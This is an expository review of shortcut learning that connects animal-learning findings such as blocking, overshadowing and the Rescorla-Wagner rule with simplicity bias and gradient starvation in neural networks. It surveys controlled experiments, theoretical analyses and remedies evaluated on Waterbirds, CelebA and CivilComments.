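In overshadowing, two signals appear together from the start and the animal learns mostly about the stronger one. After eight shocks preceded by a light and a quiet noise, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Both signals predicted the shock perfectly, but the light was easier to learn about. Kamin proposed that overshadowing is a form of blocking, in which the rats learn about the light first and this then blocks learning about the noise. In support of this, the effect vanished with a stronger shock, which made rats learn quickly about either signal, even though the noise was no louder.

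### Learning stops when the error is gone

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. As Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, present it, the strength *V*<sub>A</sub> of the link between signal A and the outcome changes on each trial by

Δ*V*<sub>A</sub> = αβ(λ − *V*<sub>T</sub>)

The outcome sets λ, the most an animal can learn about that outcome. *V*<sub>T</sub> is the combined strength of all the signals present, so λ − *V*<sub>T</sub> is the error in the animal's prediction. α and β set the speed of learning, and α depends on the signal while β depends on the outcome. The animal learns about every signal on a trial from the same error, so learning about one signal can remove the error it needs to learn about another.

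Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.4 for both signals. If noise and light appear together from the start, the first error is 1 and each signal gains 0.4. Their combined strength is now 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.2, so each gains another 0.08. On the third trial the error is 0.04 and each gains 0.016. Both end up close to 0.5.

If the noise comes alone first, its strength rises from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.64 and then to 0.784. After 16 trials it is 0.9997. When the light is added, the error is only 0.0003, so the light gains 0.4 × 0.0003, or about 0.0001. More trials with both signals add little to the light's strength, because almost no error is left to learn from.

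The rule also accounts for overshadowing. If αβ is 0.4 for the light but 0.05 for a quiet noise, the light gains eight times as much strength as the noise on every trial. By the time the error is gone, the light has a strength of about 0.89 and the noise about 0.11.

Gradient descent makes the same update in a model that adds up the strengths of the features present and has the loss ½(λ − *V*<sub>T</sub>)². The slope of this loss with respect to each strength is −(λ − *V*<sub>T</sub>), and αβ corresponds to the step size η. In neural networks, the counterpart of blocking is gradient starvation.

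Anything that restores the prediction error should restart learning. Kamin made the shock four times as strong when he introduced the light, which raised λ above what the noise predicted. The ratio for the light fell to 0.14. Exceptions to a shortcut help a model in a similar way. The CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin after training with a few randomly placed coins.

Blocking fits CoinRun better than Waterbirds. In CoinRun, the end of the level predicted the reward perfectly during training, so the coin gave no extra information about the reward, just as the light gave Kamin's rats no extra information about the shock. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training pictures, so a model that relies on the background still makes errors, which it can remove only by using the bird.

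The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh proposed an alternative to the Rescorla-Wagner explanation of blocking, in which animals learn to pay less attention to signals that predict poorly compared with the others present. In his version, α falls for the added signal, and the error depends on that signal alone. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has several causes.

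Researchers also disagree about how reliable the effect is. Maes and colleagues failed to find blocking in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, blames features of their method, including how noticeable and how independent the signals were. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, a 2025 study of people in a virtual maze, did not find blocking either. It notes that several current theories predict little blocking when both signals are of the same kind, such as two sights. But *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* found blocking in crickets, and *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* found it in mice that learned to expect food. The mice needed prolonged training with a visual signal before it would block another one. Blocking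 therefore seems to be real but to depend on the signals and the training.

Blocking may affect people outside the laboratory. The sounds lifts make on arrival indicate whether they are going up or down, but in *Ears Wide Shut* none of more than 1,100 people had ever realised this, although they took a lift at least once every two weeks on average. The study suggests blocking as one possible explanation, but it did not control what people had learned first, so they may never have needed the sounds.

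### Where people differ from the models

Inattentional blindness usually ends when the competing task does. In experiments with a cross and an unexpected object, people typically see the object once they know to look for it. Asking them again about what they have already watched helps less. Of Simons and Chabris's viewers who did not mention the event when first asked, only one mentioned it in answer to a later question.

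An image classifier has no competing task when it labels a cow on a beach. People can also miss an unstated condition without being distracted, as when more than a quarter of those polled chose walking to the car wash. The classifier will normally give the same answer to the same picture until someone retrains it. Language models are more like people in this respect, since a changed prompt often helped them recognise an impossible task or use a solution they had overlooked.

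People also differ from networks in which features they prefer. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, taught people a made-up name for an unfamiliar object and then asked which other objects had the same name. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all gave more weight to shape than to size or texture. This preference for shape grew with age, and in young children it was much stronger for naming than for grouping objects that go together. Children may develop it partly by learning words, while ImageNet training does little to promote it in networks.

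### Comparing people and machines fairly

A difference in behaviour doesn't always reflect a difference in ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does under particular conditions. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity, but they still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

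Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, one of which is to give machines human limits. When researchers made networks view adversarial examples through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to make the networks call a cat a dog also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

Researchers have also given people a machine's limits. Some networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These mistakes are less strange given that the networks must choose a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

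Comparing people with networks sometimes requires a different version of the test for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually when researchers used pieces chosen to suit people, but it also dropped suddenly when the pieces were chosen to suit networks.

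*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research showing that extra demands in a test can mask a model's abilities. CORE-100's requirement of an answer on the first line is one such demand. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, also warns against scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. The gorilla studies show how easily we could overestimate that competence.

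Firestone's argument is weaker on shape and texture. He takes Geirhos and colleagues' training on repainted pictures as evidence that networks had been able to use shape all along. But that result comes from a newly trained network, so it shows only that a network of that design can learn to use shape. The test in which babies stared at floating objects showed what the babies already knew. Burgert and colleagues' experiment is closer to that test because it did not retrain the networks.

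Firestone also describes a difference that he thinks remains when the comparison is fair. People need about six examples to learn one task that requires judging whether two shapes are the same, but in a 2018 study the best of nine convolutional networks was no better than chance after a million examples. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit in networks without feedback from later layers to earlier ones. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning tasks. The networks' failure was therefore weaker evidence of a fundamental limit than it had seemed, although people still learned from far fewer examples.

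## Training experiments in which the features are controlled

Kamin could demonstrate blocking because he decided what the light and the noise predicted. Researchers have the same control over a network when they build its training data. They can set how well each feature predicts the correct output, make one feature harder to extract than another, and see which one the trained network relies on. The data are artificial, but the experiments can isolate causes that remain uncertain in case reports.

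### Features that predict equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures that each showed one shape in one colour and one texture. In one training set, each shape had its own colour (every triangle might be red, for example), so either feature gave the right label. In another, each shape had its own texture.

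The researchers then used probes to measure how much information about each feature the networks' activations contained. When AlexNet had been trained on the first set, a probe could read out colour almost perfectly but shape much less accurately. When it had been trained on the second, a probe read out shape more accurately than texture. In some layers, the feature that the probe read out less accurately was harder to read out than it had been before training.

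An untrained network has random parameters, but its activations still contain a good deal of information about the picture. Probes on untrained networks read out colour best, then shape, then texture. The order was the same after training, so the feature that probes would read out best could be predicted before training began. These results concern what a probe can find, so they don't show which feature decided the networks' answers.

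In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on pictures in which an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all pointed to the same one of three categories. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these cues conflicted, to see which cue the networks followed. A small blue triangle, for example, might belong to the first category by size, the second by shape and the third by colour.

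The team trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each ten times. All three relied on colour almost every time. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not among the useful cues, the networks mostly relied on size.

To find out why, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training pictures. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not fully learn orientation. Networks therefore favoured the cues that needed the fewest parameters to learn.

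Another test gave a slightly different order. The researchers took networks that relied on a single cue, randomly disturbed their parameters and trained them again. Networks that had relied on colour went back to it even after large disturbances, while the others shifted towards relying on colour. Reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than reliance on size. The evidence that colour comes first is therefore stronger than the evidence for the order of shape and size.

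When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three fully explained the networks' accuracy, so there was probably another cue that nobody had labelled, which is hard to rule out with real photographs even in a controlled experiment.

### Counting the pieces of a boundary

Colour and shape differ in many ways, so it is hard to say exactly what makes one simpler than the other. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used features whose simplicity they could measure. A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it labels one way from those it labels the other way. They defined a feature as simpler if the boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

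The simplest feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along the number line. Separating *k* bands takes *k* − 1 cuts, so five bands take four.

In the main dataset, each example had one of these simple features and 49 five-band features, any of which was enough to determine the label. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label and left everything else unchanged.

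Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features at once changed neither its accuracy nor the distribution of its scores. So the network was just as confident when many of the complex features pointed to the other class. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and it held with 249 complex features and 2,000 hidden units.

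When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones. So neither the size of the networks nor the amount of data had prevented the original networks from using more than one feature.

The researchers found the same pattern with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or a truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and shuffling the photographs among the pictures did not change their answers. A person would notice the vehicle as easily as the digit. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it was able to learn to distinguish cars from trucks.

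Shah and colleagues tried two common ways of making networks more reliable: combining the answers of several independently trained networks, and training on adversarial examples. In both cases the networks still ignored every complex feature.

### When the simple feature predicts less well

A network that uses only one of several perfectly predictive features loses no accuracy until conditions change. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature less predictive than the others. In 10% of the examples, its value was close to zero and uninformative. A classifier using only this feature could be right on those examples only by chance, which limited its overall accuracy to 95%. The complex features, now with seven bands, still predicted the label perfectly.

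The researchers tuned the learning rate and other training settings for six networks of different sizes. The best versions scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, although any one of the complex features would have allowed 100%. Shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance.

The networks probably didn't switch because they had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple feature. They classified 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples correctly, which is more than they could have done with the simple feature alone. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, little loss remains to train it to use a better feature. The same may have happened to the Waterbirds network that correctly labelled all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land.

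Hermann and Lampinen found a less extreme version of this effect. They gave a network lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature that the network could extract with a weighted sum. The second half contained a hard feature that depended on a combination of digits, none of which was informative on its own. The hard feature's predictivity was always 0.9, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8.

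As the easy feature became more predictive in this experiment, the network gradually shifted its reliance from the hard feature to the easy one. Networks can therefore rely on more than one feature at once, and the all-or-nothing result in Shah's experiments depends partly on the data.

### Amplifying a feature

An easy feature and a hard one usually require different calculations. Hermann and colleagues removed this difference by using two features of the same kind and making one of them stronger in the input. Each example starts with two numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the shortcut and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core feature. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and a feature's predictivity is how often its sign gives the right label. The network receives a list of 100 numbers:

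*x* = α<sub>s</sub>*z*<sub>s</sub>*w*<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>*z*<sub>c</sub>*w*<sub>c</sub>

Here *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>c</sub> are fixed random directions, and α<sub>s</sub> and α<sub>c</sub> set each feature's strength. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information about the label, because a classifier can undo it by dividing by 64. The best possible classifier therefore makes the same decisions regardless of the strengths.

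The researchers tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of *z*<sub>s</sub> and *z*<sub>c</sub>. For each feature, they calculated how closely the network's answers followed its sign:

*c* = | (2/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> sign(*z*<sub>i</sub>) |

In this formula *n* is the number of combinations and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the network's answer, written as 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A network that always follows the feature has a *c* of 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to it has a *c* of 0. The difference *c*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>c</sub> measures relative reliance on the shortcut. The shortcut bias is how far this exceeds the value for the best possible classifier:

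shortcut bias = (*c*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>c</sub>)<sub>network</sub> − (*c*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>c</sub>)<sub>optimal</sub>

When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks favoured the amplified one. They also showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut had a predictivity of only 0.85 but was 64 times as strong as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that networks can prefer a less predictive feature if it is available enough.

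A positive bias shows only that a network relies on the shortcut more than the best classifier does. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.90, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, a relative reliance of about −0.67. The network then relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature only if its bias exceeds 0.67. When the predictivities are equal, the best classifier's relative reliance is 0, so any positive bias means that the network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

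The network's design also affected the bias, which was larger in deeper networks trained on the same data. Networks usually apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks without such a function can only calculate weighted sums of their inputs, and these linear networks had little bias. Adding a nonlinear function to a single hidden layer was enough to produce a bias. The paper's mathematical analysis gives the same result for a simplified network.

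Hermann and colleagues then used the two numbers to set the colours of a circle and a square, and varied the size of the shapes. When the shapes were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. When the circle's relative size was fixed at four, the network was biased towards it even when it was less predictive than the square. This could help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does. It also fits the researchers' finding that enlarging the bird in Waterbirds pictures improved accuracy when bird and background conflicted.

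### More data, or different data first

Shah's networks had enough examples to learn the complex features, but more examples might still have changed which ones they used. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will change features by treating learning as data compression. In their account, a rule has a fixed cost *L*, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a cost *D* for its errors on each example. With *N* examples, the total is

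cost = *L* + *N*·*D*

A simple shortcut has a small *L* but a larger *D*. The more complex rule becomes cheaper when *N* exceeds

(*L*<sub>complex</sub> − *L*<sub>simple</sub>) / (*D*<sub>simple</sub> − *D*<sub>complex</sub>)

Suppose a rule based on shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves half a bit per example. The shape rule is then worth using only if there are more than 20,000 examples.

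The researchers tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark at the edge of the picture also predicted the label. In one set-up, networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, they switched from shape to the watermark, which was more predictive but required them to learn many separate patterns. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

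More data can therefore stop a model from relying on a simple shortcut and make it rely on a complicated one. This matters for the hospital X-rays because subtle traces of equipment or image processing may be more like the watermark than the colour. Nobody measured how reliance on those traces changed with the number of images.

The order of the examples matters too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments in which the label was an object's shape, and texture usually matched the shape. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network correctly classified 89.4% of pictures in which the two matched but only 5.6% of those in which they conflicted. When its training began with randomly textured pictures, its accuracy on conflicting pictures was 81.2%. After ordinary training, a small vision transformer also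 did poorly on conflicting pictures, classifying 3.8% of them correctly, compared with 100% of matching ones.

This looks like a useful form of blocking, with shape as the signal learned first. Degrading the pictures while texture still predicted the label helped less. The order of features also varies between experiments. The networks here relied more on texture than on shape, whereas shape was easier to read out than texture in Hermann and Lampinen's networks. The two studies used different pictures, textures and measurements.

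### Transformers trained on strings of digits

The vision transformers in these experiments favoured easy cues as strongly as the other networks did. Researchers have tested transformers more closely on strings of zeros and ones, because they can calculate the best possible answer for such strings.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used features based on parity, which is whether the number of ones at unknown positions in a string is odd or even. Longer strings make a parity feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive. Transformers did better than simple feedforward networks when labels were flipped, but worse when strings were long. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

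Paren's results with two features are more encouraging than Shah's. One feature had 8 digits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other varied in length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every combination tested. The transformers also trained for longer when they had more examples.

The networks did worse with more competing features. Five features had a predictivity of 0.6, and a sixth predicted the label perfectly. Given 8,000 examples, neither kind of network learned to use the perfect feature when that feature had 10 or more digits, unless the weak features were extremely short. The networks still fitted about 99.9% of the examples, apparently by memorising them. An unlimited supply of new examples improved the feedforward networks but often made the transformers worse, so more data does not always help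 within a fixed amount of training.

Noise in the input can also stop a network from learning a complex rule. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, randomly flipped digits in the training strings but kept the original labels. They chose a rule for which a much simpler alternative fitted the noisy strings about equally well. Transformers learned the alternative and failed on clean strings. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, also failed, but because they memorised the training data. When the researchers changed the loss to penalise simple solutions, transformers could learn the true rule, but only if the penalty was the right size. The noise was relatively heavy, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that natural data may contain less.

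### Which country is larger?

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest link between these experiments and large language models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, they asked models which of two countries is larger. Texts mention large countries more often on average, so naming the more frequently mentioned country is a useful shortcut. It fails for France and Brazil, because France appears more often in the training text but Brazil is larger.

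The researchers trained language models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with varying numbers of sentences that correctly compared two countries. At intervals during training, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict the language model's answers from how often it had seen each country, the order of the countries in the question, and their true areas. They measured each factor's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it.

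| Comparison sentences, % of training data | Early answers | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01 | Follow frequency | Follow position in the question |
| 0.1 | Follow frequency | Follow position briefly, then area |
| 1 | Follow frequency | Follow area |

Always choosing the first country would be right half the time, because each pair appeared in both orders in the test. Relying on position at this stage is therefore better described as a habit than as a successful shortcut.

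Chan and colleagues also selected ordinary text in which countries appeared about equally often. The model's early reliance on frequency became much weaker, and the model learned to use area sooner when the added sentences were balanced too. This is good but imperfect evidence that uneven frequencies helped cause the shortcut, because selecting different texts also changes their topics.

The researchers then examined saved versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data. Models of all four sizes used frequency first and position later. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model learned to after about a trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion tokens.

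They tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each with a question about which item was larger and one about which was smaller. In the earliest saved version, frequency influenced the answers most in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine "smaller" questions, where the more familiar answer is usually wrong. The model had apparently not yet learned to take account of the word "smaller", which a person would notice at once. Its later stages mostly came in the same order as in the small models, though it skipped some.

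### From small datasets to the internet

The OLMo-2 results support the idea that small experiments can predict the order in which a larger model learns features. They don't establish the cause at that scale, because nobody retrained the 32-billion-parameter model on different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence, but researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

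The tendency to favour available features probably carries over to ordinary data, because it appears with many kinds of data and network. It is less certain that networks trained on such data would rely entirely on one feature. Shah's networks had a perfect or nearly perfect simple feature, and their complex features were bands on a number line, which have no close counterpart in ordinary photographs or text. Networks in other experiments divided their reliance between features or switched to a better feature when they had more data.

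Earlier training can also change which features are available. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model trained on varied data has already learned part of what a complex rule requires, so it needs fewer new examples to adopt that rule. But such training doesn't remove the problem, since Hermann and colleagues found that the availability of the background still influenced ImageNet-trained networks.

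These experiments control how predictive and how available each feature is, but nobody knows either quantity for most chatbot failures. In the car-wash question, distance may be a highly available feature that usually predicts whether walking is the right advice, while the need to bring the car takes an extra inference and rarely matters. That would fit the experiments, but nobody has measured how predictive or available either feature was in the models' training data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes a rough substitute, which is to find the examples that a small language model learns quickly and train the larger model more often on the rest. Fast learning shows that an example is easy but does not identify the feature that made it easy.

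Chatbots can also write out their reasoning, whereas most of the networks in these experiments answered immediately. Written steps don't necessarily protect a model from shortcuts. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from examples with worked steps. When a certain number in the problem was 0, 2 or 19, that number was a direct clue to the answer, and the model relied less on the intermediate steps.

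## Mathematical explanations of why one feature crowds out another

Controlled experiments show that networks favour available features, sometimes over features that predict the label better. To find out how training produces this preference, researchers have analysed models simple enough for exact calculation. Their explanations variously concern the learning signal each feature receives, the solution that training eventually approaches, the order in which a network learns features, and the number of examples needed before a complicated rule is worth learning.

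### How a shortcut weakens the learning signal

The crude scoring rule for Waterbirds, *s* = *u*·*b* + *v*·*g*, shows how one feature can take away another's learning signal. Here *u* and *v* are the weights on the bird feature *b* and the background feature *g*. The bird always indicates the right label, and the background indicates it with probability *p*.

With two labels, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), where *m* is the margin. During training, each example pushes its own margin up with a strength of

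σ(−*m*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>)

This is also the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so an example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no influence on further training.

A small increase in *u* raises every example's margin by the same amount, so the learning signal for the bird is the average of σ(−*m*) over all examples. Before training, every margin is zero, so the signal is 0.5.

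Now suppose that the background is so available that its weight reaches its best value before *u* has moved. The margin is then *v* in the majority groups and −*v* in the minority groups, and the learning signal for the background is

*p*·σ(−*v*) − (1 − *p*)·σ(*v*)

This is zero when *v* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At that point the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 − *p* in the majority groups and *p* in the minority groups. The signal for the bird has fallen to

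*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Predictivity of the shortcut, *p* | Shortcut's weight, *v* | Signal left for the core feature | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 1.4 times |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 3.5 times |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 47 times |

The last column gives the time *u* needs to overtake *v*, compared with the time it would need to reach the same value without the shortcut. The calculation assumes that *v* adjusts immediately as *u* grows. In this example the shortcut delays the core feature but doesn't permanently block it, because some signal always remains. Half of that signal comes from the minority groups, however small they are.

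The delay also depends on the background being more available than the bird. If both were equally available, the signal at the start of training would be 0.5 for the bird and *p* − 0.5, or 0.45, for a background with a predictivity of 0.95, so the bird would have the advantage. If the background is instead ten times as strong in the input, the gradient on its weight is ten times as large and each unit of weight adds ten times as much to the score, so its contribution initially grows about 90 times as fast as the bird's.

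Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction *f* also has another. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so each is enough to identify it. If training stops once the model is at least 1 − δ confident about every example in the class, its confidence about an example with only the rarer feature is at most

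1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))<sup>*f*</sup>)

If the rarer feature occurs in 10% of the examples and the model is 99.99% confident about all of them, this limit is 72%. The proof assumes that the two classes are cleanly separated and that no neuron responds to both at the start.

The researchers also trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened every dog and darkened every cat. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They concluded that brightness had crowded out features such as whiskers because it was more frequent. Brightness is probably also easier to extract, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of frequency.

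### A theorem and a penalty on confident answers

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this idea into a more general theorem. They analysed networks so wide that the output stays almost a linear function of the parameters throughout training. This simplification is called the neural tangent kernel regime. Their "features" are directions in the space of parameters that come from a mathematical decomposition, so a feature need not correspond to anything a person would name. Each has a strength, *s*<sub>1</sub> or *s*<sub>2</sub>, and the trained network has a response to each, *z*<sub>1</sub> or *z*<sub>2</sub>. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2:

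d*z*<sub>2</sub> / d(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) < 0

The theorem shows that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and the training examples mix the two features slightly. It applies to training with cross-entropy and weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Unlike the Waterbirds calculation, it concerns the end of training, so the effect it describes is lasting.

The proof covers two features and relies on an approximation for weak mixing. Hermann and colleagues object that its notion of feature strength combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem can't show which of the two causes the starvation.

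Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary between them. When the groups were just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer, changing the network's design and adding several standard penalties did not bring back the curved boundary.

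Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the model's score:

loss = ln(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>) + (κ/2)·*s*<sup>2</sup>

In the theory, this removes the terms that make one example's influence on training depend on the other examples. The penalty also gives every example the same ideal margin, at which σ(−*m*) = κ*m*. For κ = 0.1, this margin is about 1.63, and a larger margin increases the loss.

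In the Waterbirds calculation, the penalty helps by reducing the background weight that the bird's weight must exceed. With *p* = 0.95 and κ = 0.1, the background's weight settles at 1.43 instead of 2.94. The learning signal for the bird is still 0.095, so the penalty doesn't restore the signal that was lost.

The results with coloured digits fit this interpretation. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test pictures right, and one trained with the penalty got 68.4%. On pictures with the digits removed and only the colour left, both networks still followed the colour and were right 9.4% of the time, but only the ordinary network was completely certain of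 its answers. The penalty had kept the colour's influence low enough for the digit's shape to outweigh it.

This result is weak evidence that the remedy works in practice because, as Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge, the task allowed researchers to choose settings using the test pictures. Colour was also the more predictive feature during training, so the ordinary network had not missed a better one.

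A test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is closer to the usual problem. The label is hair colour, the shortcut is gender, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell by three points. Later work with more careful tuning found a much smaller gain.

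### Why a perfect feature can still lose

In the Waterbirds calculation, the bird eventually outweighs the background, but many networks still rely on the background when training ends. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to the solution that training approaches. They gave a linear classifier lists of 300 numbers. One number was the core feature, which was +1 or −1 and always matched the label. Another was a shortcut, which was +10 or −10 and whose sign matched the label with probability 0.9. The other 298 were random noise.

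After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier labelled all of them correctly, with a loss close to zero. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, it got fewer than 40% of new examples right when the researchers reversed the shortcut's link with the label. A classifier using only the core feature would have made no mistakes.

Many sets of weights can classify the training examples perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution. The max-margin solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all solutions that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

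A simplified calculation shows why this can favour a shortcut. Suppose there are 10,000 noise numbers and the shortcut fails on only ten training examples.

- Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1.
- Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 0.1, because its values are ten times as large. The square of this weight is 0.01, but the ten exceptions have a margin of −1.
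- Each exception has its own pattern of noise. Small weights matched to that pattern can raise its margin from −1 to +1 and add only about 0.0004 to the sum, or 0.004 for all ten.

The combined penalty for using the shortcut and memorising noise is about 0.014, compared with 1 for using the core feature. Overlap between the noise in different examples raises the combined penalty somewhat, but it remains much smaller than the core feature's. The memorised patterns don't recur in new examples, so the classifier gets new exceptions wrong.

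Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training examples, there are enough noise numbers for each exception, and the shortcut is strong enough in the input. That solution classifies at most half of new exceptions correctly. The theorem can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, but it doesn't give usable thresholds because its constants are unspecified.

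The argument depends on noise. Without noise, as in the Waterbirds calculation, the exceptions force a linear classifier to use the core feature.

### Making the margins equal

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. Using a shortcut as well makes the margins unequal, because it raises them in the majority groups and lowers them in the minority groups. In the crude scoring rule, these margins are *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*, which are equal only if *v* is zero. Puli and colleagues proved that, for their data, equal margins rule out any use of the shortcut or the noise when there are more examples than weights.

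They tested four loss functions that favour equal margins by increasing the loss once a margin passes a certain size. One is the penalty from *Gradient Starvation*. Another, the damped loss, reduces the score as the margin grows. They compared these with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors. The table shows accuracy in the worst group on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain social groups are a shortcut for "toxic":

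| | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned with group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Output penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Damped loss | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| **Tuned without group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
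| Output penalty | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Damped loss | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The losses helped on all three collections, even when the researchers had no record of which examples were exceptions. This is useful because people often don't know which shortcut a model is using. But each figure comes from only two runs, and even in the best case the model still misclassified about a fifth of the worst Waterbirds group.

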